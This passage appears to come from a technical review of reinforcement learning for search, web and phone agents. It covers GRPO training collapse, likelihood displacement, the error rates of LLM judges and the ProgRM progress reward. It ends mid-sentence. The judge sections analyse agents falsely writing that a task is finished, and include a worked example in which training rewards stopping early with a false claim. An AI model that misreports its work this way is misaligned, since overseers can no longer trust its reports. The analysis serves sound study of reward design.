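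Correct attempts are an imperfect standard too, because some are lucky. In *Retrieval, Reward, and Training Protocols*, Zhao, Ding and colleagues (2026) found that 3,321 of their 9,000 training questions lacked supporting articles in the 2018 copy of Wikipedia that many of these experiments use, including Wu and colleagues'. An agent trained on final outcomes still answered 1,697 of those questions correctly at least once, probably from memory in many cases. A pointless search in such an attempt would count as correct under the proxy, and GRPO would reward it.

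### Correct searches inside wrong answers

Deng, Li and colleagues (2025), in *On Group Relative Policy Optimization Collapse in Agent Search*, also measured the probability of the model's actions. They trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a smaller model from the same family, and examined the first search in each wrong attempt. They counted this search as correct if its documents matched those of a correct attempt. Few of these searches were correct early in training, but about half were by step 110 and about 60% by step 140. Over the same period, the average log-likelihood of the first action fell. It dropped below that of the second action at around step 110 and fell much faster after step 120.

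This looks like over-penalisation, but it is odd that, in its wrong answers, the agent made a correct first search more often while giving a lower probability to the words it used. Both can happen because the likelihood is that of an exact sequence of words, including the reasoning before the query. If an agent spreads its probability over many phrasings of the same search, each phrasing becomes less likely even though the search does not. The number of valid searches also stayed nearly constant. Until shortly before the collapse, then, the measurements show that the agent became less confident in its wording, but not that its searches got worse.

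We would not expect the probability of correct searches to fall from simply adding up the advantages either. Deng and colleagues used groups of five attempts, in which a lone success gets an advantage of +2 and each failure gets −0.5. If the success and 60% of the failures began with a correct search, the advantages for correct searches add up to +0.8, which should make them more likely. If their probability falls anyway, the cause must be how the updates affect one another inside the network.

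### Likelihood displacement

Penalties for wrong responses can spread to similar right ones, an effect called likelihood displacement. Researchers first described it in a different training method, which learns from pairs of preferred and rejected responses. In *On the Effect of Negative Gradient in Group Relative Deep Reinforcement Optimization*, Deng, Ren and colleagues (2025) found it in GRPO on maths problems. They call it "lazy" likelihood displacement because they include cases where the likelihood of a correct response rises only slightly, as well as cases where it falls.

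Their experiment measured the effect of a single update. For each question, they sampled eight responses and kept the question only if some were right and some wrong. They applied one GRPO update, measured the average change in the log-likelihood of the right responses, and reset the model before the next question. They repeated the test with all negative advantages set to zero. For many questions, the log-likelihood of the right responses rose several times as much without these penalties. With one of the three models, a 1.5-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek, the full update lowered the log-likelihood of the right responses for a large share of the questions.

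The smallest gains came on questions where the wrong responses were partly correct. One problem is to count the odd primes below 30. The wrong response lists the primes correctly but stops its list of odd numbers at 27, so it misses 29 and answers 8 instead of 9. Penalising that response also penalises words such as "odd", "prime" and "intersection", which the right responses need.

The penalties were still useful. For some questions, the likelihood of correct responses rose more with the penalties than without them. Training one model without any penalties also lowered its average score on five maths benchmarks by 1.3 percentage points.

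The later paper on search agents extends the mathematics to attempts with several tool calls. Take one correct response in a group. Its log-likelihood grows more slowly, and may fall, as the following quantity increases:

$$w^-\sum_{k}\sum_{k'}\alpha_{k,k'}\langle h_k,h_{k'}\rangle \;-\; w^+\sum_{k}\sum_{k''}\alpha_{k,k''}\langle h_k,h_{k''}\rangle.$$

Here $k$ runs over the tokens of that response, $k'$ over the tokens of all wrong attempts in the group, and $k''$ over those of all correct ones. The weights $w^-$ and $w^+$ are the sizes of the advantages for a failure and a success. The vector $h_k$ is the network's internal representation of the text before token $k$, so $\langle h_k,h_{k'}\rangle$ is large when two contexts look alike to the network. The factor $\alpha$ compares prediction errors:

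$$\alpha_{k,k'} = \langle e_k-\pi_k,\; e_{k'}-\pi_{k'}\rangle,$$

where $\pi_k$ lists the probabilities of all possible next tokens, and $e_k$ has a 1 for the token the agent wrote and 0 for the rest.

Deng and colleagues derive two conditions under which wrong attempts do the most damage. The network must represent them much as it represents correct attempts, which makes the inner products large, and they must have low likelihood, which makes the prediction errors large. A two-token vocabulary illustrates the second condition. If a right and a wrong attempt contain the same token in the same context, with probability $\pi$, then $\alpha = 2(1-\pi)^2$. This is 0.0002 when $\pi$ is 99% and 0.5 when it is 50%, which is 2,500 times as large. Penalties on a token therefore have almost no effect until the agent becomes less sure of it.

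Search agents often meet both conditions. Their right and wrong attempts start from the same question and often with the same search. In this paper's rugby league example, the two attempts issued nearly the same query and retrieved largely the same articles, but the wrong one left out "Cowboys". The agent also has to continue from retrieved text it did not write. Deng and colleagues found that each further round of searching lowered the likelihood of the agent's responses.

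The theorem has limits. It treats training as a smooth process without clipping and lets the internal representations vary freely. It also identifies what pulls the likelihood of a correct response down without proving that this pull must win. For that, Deng and colleagues rely on what they observed, which they divide into three phases:

1. At first the reward rises while the likelihood of correct responses barely moves.
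2. From about step 60 to step 120 the likelihood declines slowly. The reward keeps rising and the size of the gradients stays stable, so a researcher who watches only the reward sees nothing wrong.
3. After about step 120 the likelihood drops sharply, the gradients grow rapidly and the reward starts to fall.

Deng and colleagues repeated the single-update test with search agents at different points in training. In the last phase, between steps 120 and 140, one update lowered the likelihood of the correct responses for more than half of the questions. They call this a "death spiral", in which lower likelihoods produce larger prediction errors, which make the next drop larger. The agents' text also gets worse. Asked for the main character of *Green Eggs and Ham*, one agent wrote a long passage of disconnected words, broke the search format, then ran a valid search and gave the wrong answer.

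### When training collapses

At the end of this process the agent loses its ability to write. Wu and colleagues describe outputs that first turn into mixtures of letters and symbols and then repeat a single word or character. They date a collapse from the point where the average reward, having reached 98% of its peak, drops below 80% of the peak and stays there for five steps. They compared standard GRPO with a version that discards attempts containing an empty turn, meaning one with neither a valid search nor a final answer:

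| Model | Collapse under standard GRPO | Collapse with the filter |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | Step 58 of 205 | Step 65 of 205 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | Step 292 of 410 | Step 310 of 410 |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | Step 40 of 205 | Step 54 of 205 |

Deng and colleagues report a similar pattern: standard GRPO collapsed within 300 steps on all four of the Qwen2.5 models they tried.

Not every run with final-outcome rewards collapses. Zhao and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct for about 700 steps with each of four methods and varied how many different questions the agent saw. With 9,000 questions repeated five times, or 15,000 repeated three times, at least one method collapsed in the second half of training. With 45,000 questions seen once, training with plain outcome rewards was smoother. The best checkpoints from the three settings scored about the same. All three settings included a reward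 rule that penalises useful steps, so the difference in stability must have come from the data.

Step-level credit does not guarantee stability either. Tree-GRPO, which compares branches from a shared beginning to give each step its own credit, still collapsed at training step 147 of 205 in Wu and colleagues' tests. Step-level credit also does not reliably raise scores. When Zhao and colleagues compared plain outcome rewards with three step-level methods, outcome rewards gave the best average accuracy in three of five settings. If over-penalisation did much harm in these tasks, methods designed to avoid it should have won more often, although each of them adds biases. For example, one method that rewards every search for the information it gains made the agent search too much.

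Other search agents have failed in different ways. In *TAPO* (2026), which trained agents to search with both images and text, standard GRPO steadily reduced the variety of the agent's choices and how much it searched. The paper attributes this to misassigned credit, but in Deng and colleagues' runs the variety of outputs rose sharply before the collapse and the amount of searching barely changed. *CIGPO* (2026) describes a run that had stopped learning by step 200. Every attempt in every group broke the required format and received the same penalty of −2, so all advantages were zero. Groups without a signal do not change the weights, which explains why the agent could not recover but not how it reached that state.

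### Rival explanations for the collapse

The best evidence that likelihood displacement causes the collapse is an intervention by Deng and colleagues. They added a term to the training objective that resists falls in the likelihood of responses with zero or positive advantages. A weak version delayed the collapse from about step 200 to step 220, and a stronger one prevented it. But the term would resist a decline from any source, so the result shows that falling likelihood is part of the collapse but doesn't show what starts the decline.

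Wu and colleagues blame the collapse on an excess of negative updates. Negative advantages outweighed positive ones for almost all of training, so the updates pushed the agent away from its own fluent text more than towards it. Advantages in a GRPO group sum to zero across attempts, so the excess presumably arises because failed attempts contain more tokens or more searches than successful ones. When Wu and colleagues rescaled the positive advantages at one step of each attempt, training worked best when they exactly balanced the negative ones. Weaker positive advantages led to garbled text and collapse, while stronger ones kept training stable but limited the reward.

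Their experiments also offer a rough test of how much the penalties on useful steps matter for stability. They changed standard GRPO in three stages on Qwen2.5-7B and counted outputs with a perplexity above 50, which in practice meant nonsense:

| Change, added to those above it | Nonsensical outputs |
|---|---|
| Stop training on the tag that opens the agent's reasoning | 7.4% |
| Reduce the penalties on probably correct searches | 6.7% |
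| Balance positive and negative advantages at the final answer | 0% |

With the first change alone, the run finished without collapsing, even though useful searches still received their full penalties. Reducing those penalties improved accuracy but hardly affected the nonsense. The order of the changes may have influenced the result, but in this experiment over-penalisation appears to have reduced accuracy more than it raised the risk of collapse.

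A different explanation starts with rounding errors. Training systems usually generate attempts with one piece of software and compute gradients with another. Both should give each token the same probability, but rounding makes the probabilities differ slightly, so the update no longer matches the agent that produced the attempts. *Defeating the Training-Inference Mismatch via FP16* (Qi, Liu and colleagues, 2025; not the WebRL team) traces much of this mismatch to BF16, the usual 16-bit number format. FP16, an older 16-bit format, represents numbers eight times as precisely but over a narrower range.

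They tested this on 1,460 maths problems that a small model already solved between 20% and 80% of the time, so a sound algorithm should reach nearly 100% accuracy. With BF16, GRPO peaked at 73% in one software framework and 84% in another, then collapsed. With FP16, training was stable, accuracy came close to 100%, and the choice of algorithm made almost no difference. The mismatch grew before every collapse.

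GRPO in FP16 still penalised every token of a wrong answer equally, so in this setting those penalties alone were not enough to cause a collapse. The maths problems involved no tools, so a collapse does not require tool output. Deng and colleagues object that numerical mismatch does not explain why PPO is more stable, and that the reward declines before the gradients finally explode. The second objection is weak, because the mismatch also grows early. Both causes could also contribute, with rounding errors starting a decline that displacement then accelerates. Training the same search agent in both formats while tracking the likelihood of its correct searches would help to separate them.

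Stale data can produce a related mismatch. When training makes many weight updates from one large batch of attempts, the later updates use attempts from an outdated version of the agent. Zhao and colleagues increased the batch from 32 to 512 questions while keeping each update the same size. Performance generally fell with Qwen3-8B but not with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, so this effect also depends on the model.

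Unfamiliar tool output is less likely to be the sole cause of collapse. The filter in the table of collapse points comes from a project that blamed collapse on improbable text written after unfamiliar tool responses. The filter delayed collapse by 7 to 18 steps but did not prevent it. In Deng and colleagues' account, unfamiliar text lowers likelihoods and so makes displacement worse. Penalising drift from the original model did not prevent collapse either when Wu and colleagues tried it with standard GRPO.

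Earlier work on search agents found PPO more stable than GRPO. PPO uses a second network that can give an early search a different advantage from the final answer, so its stability is consistent with the view that shared penalties cause training to collapse. But PPO also doesn't compare attempts within a group or divide by the group's standard deviation, and any of these differences could contribute to its stability. Although PPO was more stable, it did not always perform better. In the figures that Deng and colleagues reproduce, GRPO's best checkpoint before the collapse beat PPO on three of four Qwen2.5 models, by about one percentage point each, and lost on the fourth by eight.

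### Why flawed actions persist

Interference between similar responses can also preserve bad actions. *Rethinking Reward Miscalibration of GRPO in Agentic RL* (Liu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) studied this in ALFWorld, a text-based game of household tasks. The paper shows that pointless actions should receive negative credit on average. Many researchers had assumed that agents keep repeating these actions because they sometimes occur in successful attempts and earn credit there.

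Suppose the agent takes a flawed action with probability $q$, and the action raises the chance of failure by $r$. Attempts with the action succeed less often than the overall average by $r(1-q)$. Since the action occurs in a share $q$ of attempts, its expected advantage, before division by the standard deviation, is

$$-q(1-q)\,r.$$

Training should therefore suppress the action unless the agent always takes it.

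In ALFWorld, repeated actions occurred more often in failed attempts than in successful ones, but cases in which the agent repeated an action in five of ten trials still became more common during training. Liu and colleagues attribute this to "gradient coupling". Consecutive situations differ by only one observation, and the agent has few actions to choose from, so an update that encourages an action where it is right can also encourage it where it is wrong. They tested this by training for one step on a single situation-action pair and then measuring the probability of other pairs. The influence was strongest on the same action in a different situation.

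Liu and colleagues model the outside influence as a constant push $c$ in favour of the flawed action. The action's own penalty is largest when its probability $q$ is 0.5. Below 0.5, in what they call the "safe regime", the penalty grows as the action becomes more probable. Above 0.5, in the "danger zone", the penalty weakens as the action becomes more probable.

With $r = 0.2$ and $c = 0.032$, for example, the push and the penalty balance at $q = 0.2$ and $q = 0.8$. An action that starts below 80% settles at 20% rather than disappearing, while one that starts above 80% keeps growing. If $c$ is larger than $r/4$ (0.05 here), the penalty can never stop the growth. In practice the push fades as the agent masters the good action that causes it, but by then the flawed action may be well established. Liu and colleagues therefore recommend starting from demonstrations, so that flawed actions are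 rare when reinforcement learning begins.

Likelihood displacement is the same kind of interference as gradient coupling, but it spreads penalties from wrong responses to right ones. Gradient coupling spreads encouragement from right actions to wrong ones. How much either matters seems to depend on the task and the starting point. When the models were first trained on demonstrations, GRPO finished within about two percentage points of PPO on both ALFWorld and ScienceWorld, a text-based game of science experiments, at both model sizes. Liu and colleagues also tried the remedy from the earlier maths study, which reduces penalties on tokens that wrong responses share with right ones. It lowered performance in their tasks because the shared tokens often spell out the action, and the agent needs the penalty to learn when that action is wrong.

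## How accurate the judges of web and phone agents are

Judges sometimes mistakenly give a score of 0 to an attempt that completed the task. The false failure rate is the share of successful attempts that a judge rejects, and the false success rate is the share of failed attempts that it accepts.

A judge's overall accuracy can hide its errors when the agent rarely succeeds. *ProRe* (Dai, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) tested several judges on a phone agent that completed only 7.9% of its tasks. The older judges were up to 94% accurate on its attempts, but a judge that rejected every attempt would have been 92% accurate.

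### Why judges misread attempts

Most judges work from screenshots, which may not show whether the agent completed the task. In one of Dai and colleagues' examples, an agent has to take two photos, but even a person could not tell from the screenshots whether it took them. Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026) point out in *VeriCUA* that different application states can produce identical screenshots, for instance when the contents of a saved file differ. In an example from *Agentic Reward Modeling* (2026), an agent had to turn on Do Not Disturb on an Ubuntu computer. The screenshots were inconclusive, so the verifier opened the menus and then checked the system settings from the command line.

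A judge can also misinterpret the information it is given. One agent in Dai and colleagues' tests turned on Bluetooth by pressing "Pair new device", which switches Bluetooth on automatically. The judge did not recognise this and got the verdict wrong. Another agent correctly moved a note out of a folder, but the judge confused the note with a similarly named file still in the folder.

Many judges also read the agent's account of its actions. Sun, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *OSReward*, found that removing this account changed 22.7% of verdicts, while giving the judge a different selection of screenshots changed only 5–7%. An agent that wrongly writes that it has finished can therefore mislead the judge, but accuracy fell by 7.2 percentage points when the account was removed.

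Sometimes the success criterion is the problem. Xiong and colleagues describe an agent that had to add text to the top of a note but put it below the existing text. Other judges accepted the attempt because the text was there. In other cases the user's wishes are unclear. Rosset and colleagues ask whether a table booked through OpenTable counts if the user named Resy. Their annotators agreed only moderately on outcomes, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.53–0.57, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is full agreement.

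Checking programs avoid these ambiguities by fixing the criterion in advance, but a program that accepts only one route or form of answer will reject correct results that use another.

### Measured error rates

The standard test of judges for web agents is AgentRewardBench (Lù and colleagues, 2025), which contains 1,302 attempts by four agents on five benchmarks, labelled by experts. According to Rosset and colleagues' summary, no model-based judge in the original study exceeded 70% precision, so at least 30% of the attempts that each judge accepted had failed. *OS-Themis* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives figures for a portion with 295 successes and 811 failures. Because failures are so common in this portion, a judge that accepts even a modest share of them has low precision.

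Dai and colleagues tested their judge, ProRe, on more than 3,000 attempts from three Android benchmarks, treating the results of the benchmarks' checking programs as correct. ProRe sends a second agent to inspect the phone after the first one stops. A general-purpose model writes an inspection task, such as finding the most recent photo in the gallery, and then compares what the two agents report. Inspection tasks are easier than ordinary ones; on one benchmark, the same agent completed 66.7% of inspection tasks and 53.6% of ordinary tasks. ProRe's average accuracy was 93.7%, compared with 88.4% for the best older judge. It cost about six cents per attempt, while the others cost one or two cents.

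Li and colleagues built a broader benchmark of 1,409 attempts on Ubuntu, Windows, macOS, Android and the web. About half the attempts succeeded, and checking programs again supplied the labels. Their judge, OS-Themis, picks out milestones on the way to the goal and checks each against the screens before and after it. A reviewer model then looks for gaps before a final model gives the verdict. Xiong and colleagues reran OS-Themis on this benchmark with at most ten screenshots per attempt and compared it with their own task-adaptive rubrics, which combine a checklist retrieved for one of eight types of task with up to two checks drawn from the wording of the instruction. Without either part, one judge model's accuracy fell from 86.9% to 81.5%.

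Sun and colleagues collected 1,019 new attempts on the web, Windows, Ubuntu and Android. Three annotators labelled each attempt, and two senior reviewers settled disagreements. The researchers then tested 27 models as judges, giving each the last five screenshots and the text of the agent's reasoning and actions.

| Study | Judge | False failure rate | False success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentRewardBench, figures from Li and colleagues | Seven prompted judges | 10–26% | 10–18% |
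| The same | Checking programs | 44% | 4% |
| Dai and colleagues | Without inspection | 7% | 16% |
| The same | With repeated inspection | 5% | 5% |
| Xiong and colleagues | OS-Themis, average of eight models | 25% | 10% |
| The same | Task-adaptive rubrics, average of eight models | 14% | 13% |
| Sun and colleagues | GPT-4o | 3% | 31% |
| The same | Claude Opus 4.8 | 9% | 11% |

Most of these rates can be calculated from the published precision, recall and accuracy. The test sets differ in difficulty, so comparisons between studies are only rough. The labels are also open to dispute. Rosset and colleagues re-examined 30 attempts that AgentRewardBench's annotators had marked as successes and judged eight to be failures.

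Results from October 2026 are less encouraging. Wang and colleagues trained a small model to decide what a second agent should inspect and when to stop. It agreed with the checking programs on 82% of desktop attempts, 77.5% of phone attempts and 63% of attempts at a hard set of web tasks. GPT-5.4, prompted to do the same job, matched it on the desktop but reached only 64% on phones and 58.5% on the web. A judge with access to the device can still fail if it requests the wrong evidence. In one task, every slide of a presentation needed notes, so a single slide without notes would prove failure. GPT-5.4 requested a full slide-by-slide comparison and never reached a verdict.

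The verifier in *VeriCUA* (2026), a different paper with the same short title, abstains from judging when a recording contains no evidence for a requirement. This avoids guessing but leaves some attempts without a reward.

### Which error dominates

Ordinary prompted judges mark failed attempts as successes more often than they mark successful attempts as failures. Across the 27 models Sun and colleagues tested, these false successes outnumbered false failures by three to one, and by about two to one among the strongest models. In two-thirds of all errors, the judge accepted an incomplete task. Judges therefore misjudge partly successful attempts more than any other kind, usually in the agent's favour.

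The bias is worse on difficult cases. Sun and colleagues selected 284 attempts, mostly ones on which their annotators had disagreed. The best judge was right on 69.7% of the 284, about as many as a judge would get right by rejecting every attempt, since 70% were failures.

In Li and colleagues' original tests, by contrast, both judges rejected successes more often than they accepted failures. ZeroGUI, a simpler judge that saw only the last two screenshots, rejected 43% of successful attempts on average, and OS-Themis rejected 30%. Both accepted 10% of failures or fewer. Seeing too few screenshots explains much of ZeroGUI's result. When Xiong and colleagues gave it ten screenshots instead of two, its false failure rate fell from 29% to 15% with their set of models, while its false success rate rose only from about 13% to 15%.

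A judge's leniency depends on the whole set-up, including the model, the instructions and the evidence it is given. The same model, GPT-5-mini, rejected every attempt in Li and colleagues' benchmark when used with DigiRL's judging method, but accepted 94% of the successful attempts in Sun and colleagues' tests.

Designers can make a judge accept fewer failures by letting it reject more successes. Adding the reviewer to OS-Themis raised its precision from 85.7% to 92.8% but lowered the share of successes it accepted from 88.4% to 82.3%. Rosset and colleagues' verifier accepted 1% and 8% of failures on two sets of web attempts, but rejected nearly a third of successes on both. Some of those rejections may have been right, because when annotators saw the verifier's reasoning, they changed 16.6% of their outcome labels, nearly always from success to failure.

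### What each error does to the update

Li and colleagues analyse a simple case in which an attempt either succeeds, with probability $p$, or fails. The judge accepts a share $\rho$ of successes and a share $\alpha$ of failures. The expected reward is then

$$\rho p + \alpha(1-p) = \alpha + (\rho-\alpha)p.$$

As long as $\rho$ exceeds $\alpha$, raising the reward means raising the true success rate. Errors only shrink the expected update, multiplying it by $\rho-\alpha$. With the rates in Sun and colleagues' tests, this factor is 0.80 for Claude Opus 4.8 and 0.66 for GPT-4o. An extra percentage point of false failures shrinks the update as much as an extra point of false successes.

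Individual updates can still be badly wrong. Suppose all eight attempts in a GRPO group succeed. If the judge accepts them all, every advantage is zero. If it rejects one, that attempt gets an advantage of −2.65 and the others get +0.38 each. If errors are independent, a judge that rejects 9% of successes will reject at least one attempt in about half of such groups. The updates to steps shared by all the attempts largely cancel out, but whatever distinguished the rejected attempt becomes less likely.

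If all eight attempts fail, correct verdicts would again leave the weights unchanged. But if the judge accepts one of them, that attempt gets an advantage of +2.65 and the other seven get −0.38 each, even if some of them made more progress. With a false success rate of 11%, about 61% of all-fail groups would contain at least one such error. Even a good judge can therefore cause misleading updates on tasks the agent cannot yet do.

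Random errors mostly average out over many groups, but consistent ones do not. Li and colleagues' two-outcome model cannot represent a judge that favours one type of failure over another. For example, suppose an agent has found the orchid article and can either try to bookmark it or stop and write that the task is done. Trying works 60% of the time. The judge accepts 90% of finished attempts, 10% of missed taps and 70% of false claims. The average rewards are

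$$0.6 \times 0.9 + 0.4 \times 0.1 = 0.58 \quad\text{for trying}, \qquad 0.70 \quad\text{for stopping}.$$

Training would teach the agent to stop early, which would lower its true success rate from 60% to zero. In a related case, Yang and colleagues found that with their weak off-the-shelf judge, the reward rose while measured success fell. Consistent false failures can do similar damage. If a judge always rejects attempts that turn on Bluetooth through "Pair new device", the agent will learn to avoid a route that works.

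Judges make both random and consistent errors. When Sun and colleagues reran the same judge on the same attempts, with some randomness in its output, 6–9% of verdicts changed. Different judges also tended to fail on the same attempts, so a majority vote of the best three was only about a point better than the best single judge.

### How much accuracy an agent needs

The harm from false successes depends on how often the agent succeeds. Dai and colleagues prove a lemma about an agent that tries a task up to $N$ times and submits the first attempt the judge accepts, or the last attempt if the judge accepts none. The agent succeeds with probability $p_a$ on each try, and the judge is right with probability $p_c$, whether the attempt succeeded or failed. They give the final success rate as

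$$P = \frac{p_a p_c}{q}\left[1-(1-q)^N\right] + p_a(1-q)^N, \qquad q = p_a p_c + (1-p_a)(1-p_c).$$

Here $q$ is the chance that the judge accepts an attempt, and $p_a p_c/q$ is the share of accepted attempts that really succeeded.

The last term is slightly too large because it assumes a rejected final attempt is as likely to have succeeded as any other. With $N=1$, the judge cannot affect the result, so $P$ should equal $p_a$, but the formula gives a higher number for any judge better than chance. The correct last term is $p_a(1-p_c)(1-q)^{N-1}$. With this correction, an agent that succeeds on 30% of attempts and has five tries has an overall success rate of 58% if the judge is 80% accurate, 70% if it is 90% accurate, and 83% if it is always right.

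With ProRe as the judge, retries raised one phone agent's success rate from 56.5% to 67.2%, 3.9 points more than with the other judges. The lemma assumes that the judge's errors are independent, so retries would help less if the same misleading screen caused an error each time.

Although the lemma is about retries, the ratio $p_a p_c/q$ also matters in training because it is the share of rewarded attempts that actually succeeded. For an agent that succeeds 30% of the time with a 90% accurate judge, the share is 79%. If the agent succeeds only 5% of the time, the share is 32%, so about two-thirds of the rewards go to failures. For this reason, Li and colleagues prefer to reduce false successes even if this adds some false failures, provided that the judge still recognises most successes.

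### Whether better verdicts help

More accurate judges have produced better agents in some training runs. Li and colleagues started with an 8-billion-parameter agent that completed 47.6% of the tasks in AndroidWorld, a phone benchmark. Training with ZeroGUI as the judge raised this to 51.7%, and training with the more accurate OS-Themis raised it to 54.7%. Both judges used the same underlying model.

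Xiong and colleagues found smaller differences between judges when they trained an agent on MobileWorld, another phone benchmark. The agent's success rate rose from 19.7% to 23.9% with task-adaptive rubrics, 23.1% with DigiRL's judge, and 22.2% with either ZeroGUI or OS-Themis. DigiRL's judge did better than ZeroGUI even though it had been less accurate on Li and colleagues' benchmark. MobileWorld has only 117 tasks in this set-up, so the gaps amount to one or two tasks.

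Cost limits which judge a project can use. Sun and colleagues estimate that a modest training run needs 51,200 verdicts, which would cost about $4,000 with Claude Opus 4.8. They trained a 9-billion-parameter judge that would produce the same number for about $68. Training cut its false success rate from 40% to 14% but raised its false failure rate from 1% to 13%.

None of this helps when an attempt really was unfinished, because its correct score is still 0. On one set of web tasks, Rosset and colleagues' verifier passed 63.5% of a GPT-5 agent's attempts on execution but 39.9% on outcome, so nearly a quarter of the attempts were well executed and still failed.

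OS-Themis records which milestones an attempt reached, but the agent being trained receives only a final reward of 0 or 1. Li and colleagues leave rewards for individual milestones to future work. Their results also show that milestones cannot simply replace the final verdict. When they counted an attempt as successful only if it passed every milestone, the judge recognised 5% of real successes, because most successful attempts included at least one step that the verifier marked as failed.

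## ProgRM, a reward model that estimates progress

In May 2025, *PROGRM* introduced ProgRM, a reward model that estimates after every step how much of the task is complete. It rewards each step for the progress that step adds, so an agent can get credit for the useful part of a failed attempt.

### The progress estimate and the reward

Let $p_t$ be the estimated share of task $g$ that is complete after step $t$:

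$$p_t = \mathrm{Prog}(s_t; g) \in [0, 1].$$

The reward for a step is the gain over the last $k$ steps:

$$r_t = p_t - p_{t-k}.$$

The main experiments use $k=1$, so each step is rewarded only for the progress it adds. The rewards in an attempt then sum to the final progress estimate minus the initial one. A finished attempt gets a total reward of about 1 and a half-finished one about 0.5, so the agent maximises its average progress rather than its success rate.

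The estimate comes from Qwen2.5-7B with a small extra network on top that outputs a number between 0 and 1. The model reads the instructions, all earlier actions and a text description of the latest screen. For a step with progress label $p^*$, training minimises

$$-p^*\log p - (1-p^*)\log(1-p),$$

which is smallest when the estimate $p$ equals the label. If similar situations have different labels, the best estimate is their average.

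Getting the labels is the difficult part, because human annotation and reruns from the middle of an attempt are both too costly here. The simplest automatic rule would label step $t$ of a successful attempt of length $T$ as $t/T$, but this counts a pointless scroll as progress and gives no sensible labels for failed attempts. The researchers instead assumed that the steps successful attempts have in common are the ones that matter.

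### Recipes

Their algorithm uses the longest common subsequence of two attempts, which is the longest list of actions that appears in both in the same order, with gaps allowed. It works as follows:

1. For each task, collect the successful attempts and measure how similar each pair is, by dividing the length of their common subsequence by the length of the shorter attempt.
2. Group the attempts so that every pair in a group has a similarity above 0.6. Different groups stand for different ways of doing the task.
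3. Reduce each group to its common subsequence, called a recipe. To save computation, the algorithm compares the first two attempts, then compares the result with the third, and so on.
4. To label any other attempt, successful or not, choose the recipe of which it completes the largest share. The steps that match the recipe are its key steps.
5. A key step that matches position $\kappa$ in a recipe of length $|L|$ gets the label $\kappa/|L|$. Every other step keeps the label of the last key step before it.

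The algorithm allows partial matches when it measures similarity. Two taps match only if they are identical, but two typed texts score between 0 and 1, depending on how close they are in meaning. Two waiting actions score only 0.4, so that idle steps do not make attempts look alike.

Suppose the orchid task also asks the agent to open its list of bookmarks at the end. One successful attempt searches, scrolls, opens the article, taps the bookmark icon and opens the list. Another searches, opens the article, taps the icon, goes back and opens the list. Each has five steps, and they share four. If the two search queries are 90% similar, the attempts' similarity is (0.9 + 3)/5 = 0.78, so they belong to the same group. Their recipe is to search, open the article, tap the icon and open the list.

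In a failed attempt, the agent might search, scroll, open the article and scroll again. This attempt matches the first two positions of the recipe, so its labels are 0.25, 0.25, 0.5 and 0.5. If the trained model reproduces these labels, the rewards are 0.25, 0, 0.25 and 0.

### What the update does with these rewards

The advantages also depend on the training algorithm, and the researchers adapted REINFORCE++ (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2025). This algorithm does without PPO's second network and compares each action's return, which here is the sum of the rewards from that step onwards, with the average for the whole batch. GRPO instead compares attempts at the same task.

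*PROGRM* discounts later rewards between actions, but not between the words of a single action. With its listed factor of 0.9, a reward two actions later counts for 81% of its value. The scheme follows *Reinforcing Language Agents via Policy Optimization with Action Decomposition* (Wen, Wan and colleagues, 2024), which showed that discounting between the words of an action wrongly treats its later words as more important.

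Consider a batch that contains the failed attempt above and one successful attempt that follows the recipe exactly. Before division by the standard deviation, and if every action has the same number of tokens, the steps of the failed attempt get these advantages:

| Step | Label | Reward | Return | Advantage with progress rewards | Advantage with a final score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.45 | +0.05 | −0.43 |
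| Scroll | 0.25 | 0 | 0.23 | −0.17 | −0.43 |
| Open the article | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.25 | −0.15 | −0.43 |
| Scroll | 0.50 | 0 | 0 | −0.40 | −0.43 |

Progress rewards make the search more likely and penalise the last scroll most. But opening the article still gets a negative advantage, close to that of the first scroll. The first scroll shares the credit for the article because it came just before the article was opened. Even in the successful attempt, the final step gets an advantage of −0.15, because only a quarter of the progress remained. As with other baselines, these penalties mostly average out. Progress rewards therefore reduce over-penalisation in this example but don't remove it.

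The batch average also affects the comparison with outcome rewards. A group in which every attempt fails has no effect under GRPO. Under REINFORCE++, those attempts fall below the batch average if the batch contains successes on other tasks, so the algorithm penalises all their steps. An outcome reward model can therefore over-penalise steps in more cases with REINFORCE++ than with GRPO.

### Weak points of the labelling rule

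Successful attempts can share steps that are not useful. If the agent habitually scrolls after opening an article, the scroll can become part of the recipe and earn a reward. The researchers list removing such meaningless actions as a future improvement.

The position rule can also count a failed attempt as complete. Suppose an agent searches, opens the article and then opens the list of bookmarks without having bookmarked anything. Its last step matches the fourth position of the recipe, so by the published formula the labels for its three steps are 0.25, 0.5 and 1.

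ProgRM also handles new routes poorly. An agent that reaches the article through a category page gets no reward until the article opens, when its label jumps to 0.5. In *Adaptive-Group Process Rewards for GUI Agents*, Shang, Liu and colleagues (2026) make this objection to milestone rewards in general and use ProgRM as one example. ProgRM can store several recipes per task, but only for routes that have already succeeded. Later methods try to adapt as the agent changes. For example, the method in *Adaptive Milestone Reward for GUI Agents* (Zheng, Mo and colleagues, 2026) updates the milestones during training.

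A recipe also requires at least one successful attempt, which the researchers wrote by hand for tasks that the agents never completed. The method would help most on these tasks, because the agent learns least from their final scores, but it is not fully automatic there.

### The WikiHow experiments

The researchers tested ProgRM on a benchmark that some of them had built earlier. In *Mobile-Env*, Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2023) copied more than 100,000 WikiHow pages so that the site's Android app would show every agent the same content. Each task is a chain of instructions. In one, the agent must look up how to hide ear gauges, then open a particular article on the subject, and finally share it. The benchmark gives a reward for each completed instruction but counts the task as a success only if the agent completes the last one. The 150 test tasks average 2.68 instructions, and people could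 do most of the tasks in five steps.

The full set has 577 tasks, which leaves 427 for training. Because the benchmark detects its own milestones, the researchers could train a second version of the progress model using those milestones as key steps instead of steps taken from recipes. Comparing the two versions shows how much worse the model does with automatic labels.

Qwen2.5-7B and GPT-4o-mini made 7,725 attempts, which the researchers expanded to 10,438. To add failures, they paired an attempt with the instructions for a different task or let an agent act at random. To add successes, they inserted or removed actions that had no effect, such as scrolling down and then back up. In the final set, successful attempts averaged 14 steps and failed ones 27.

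All the trained agents started from Qwen2.5-7B. The researchers first trained it on successful attempts and then applied reinforcement learning with each reward model. They reported percentages, which convert to whole tasks as follows:

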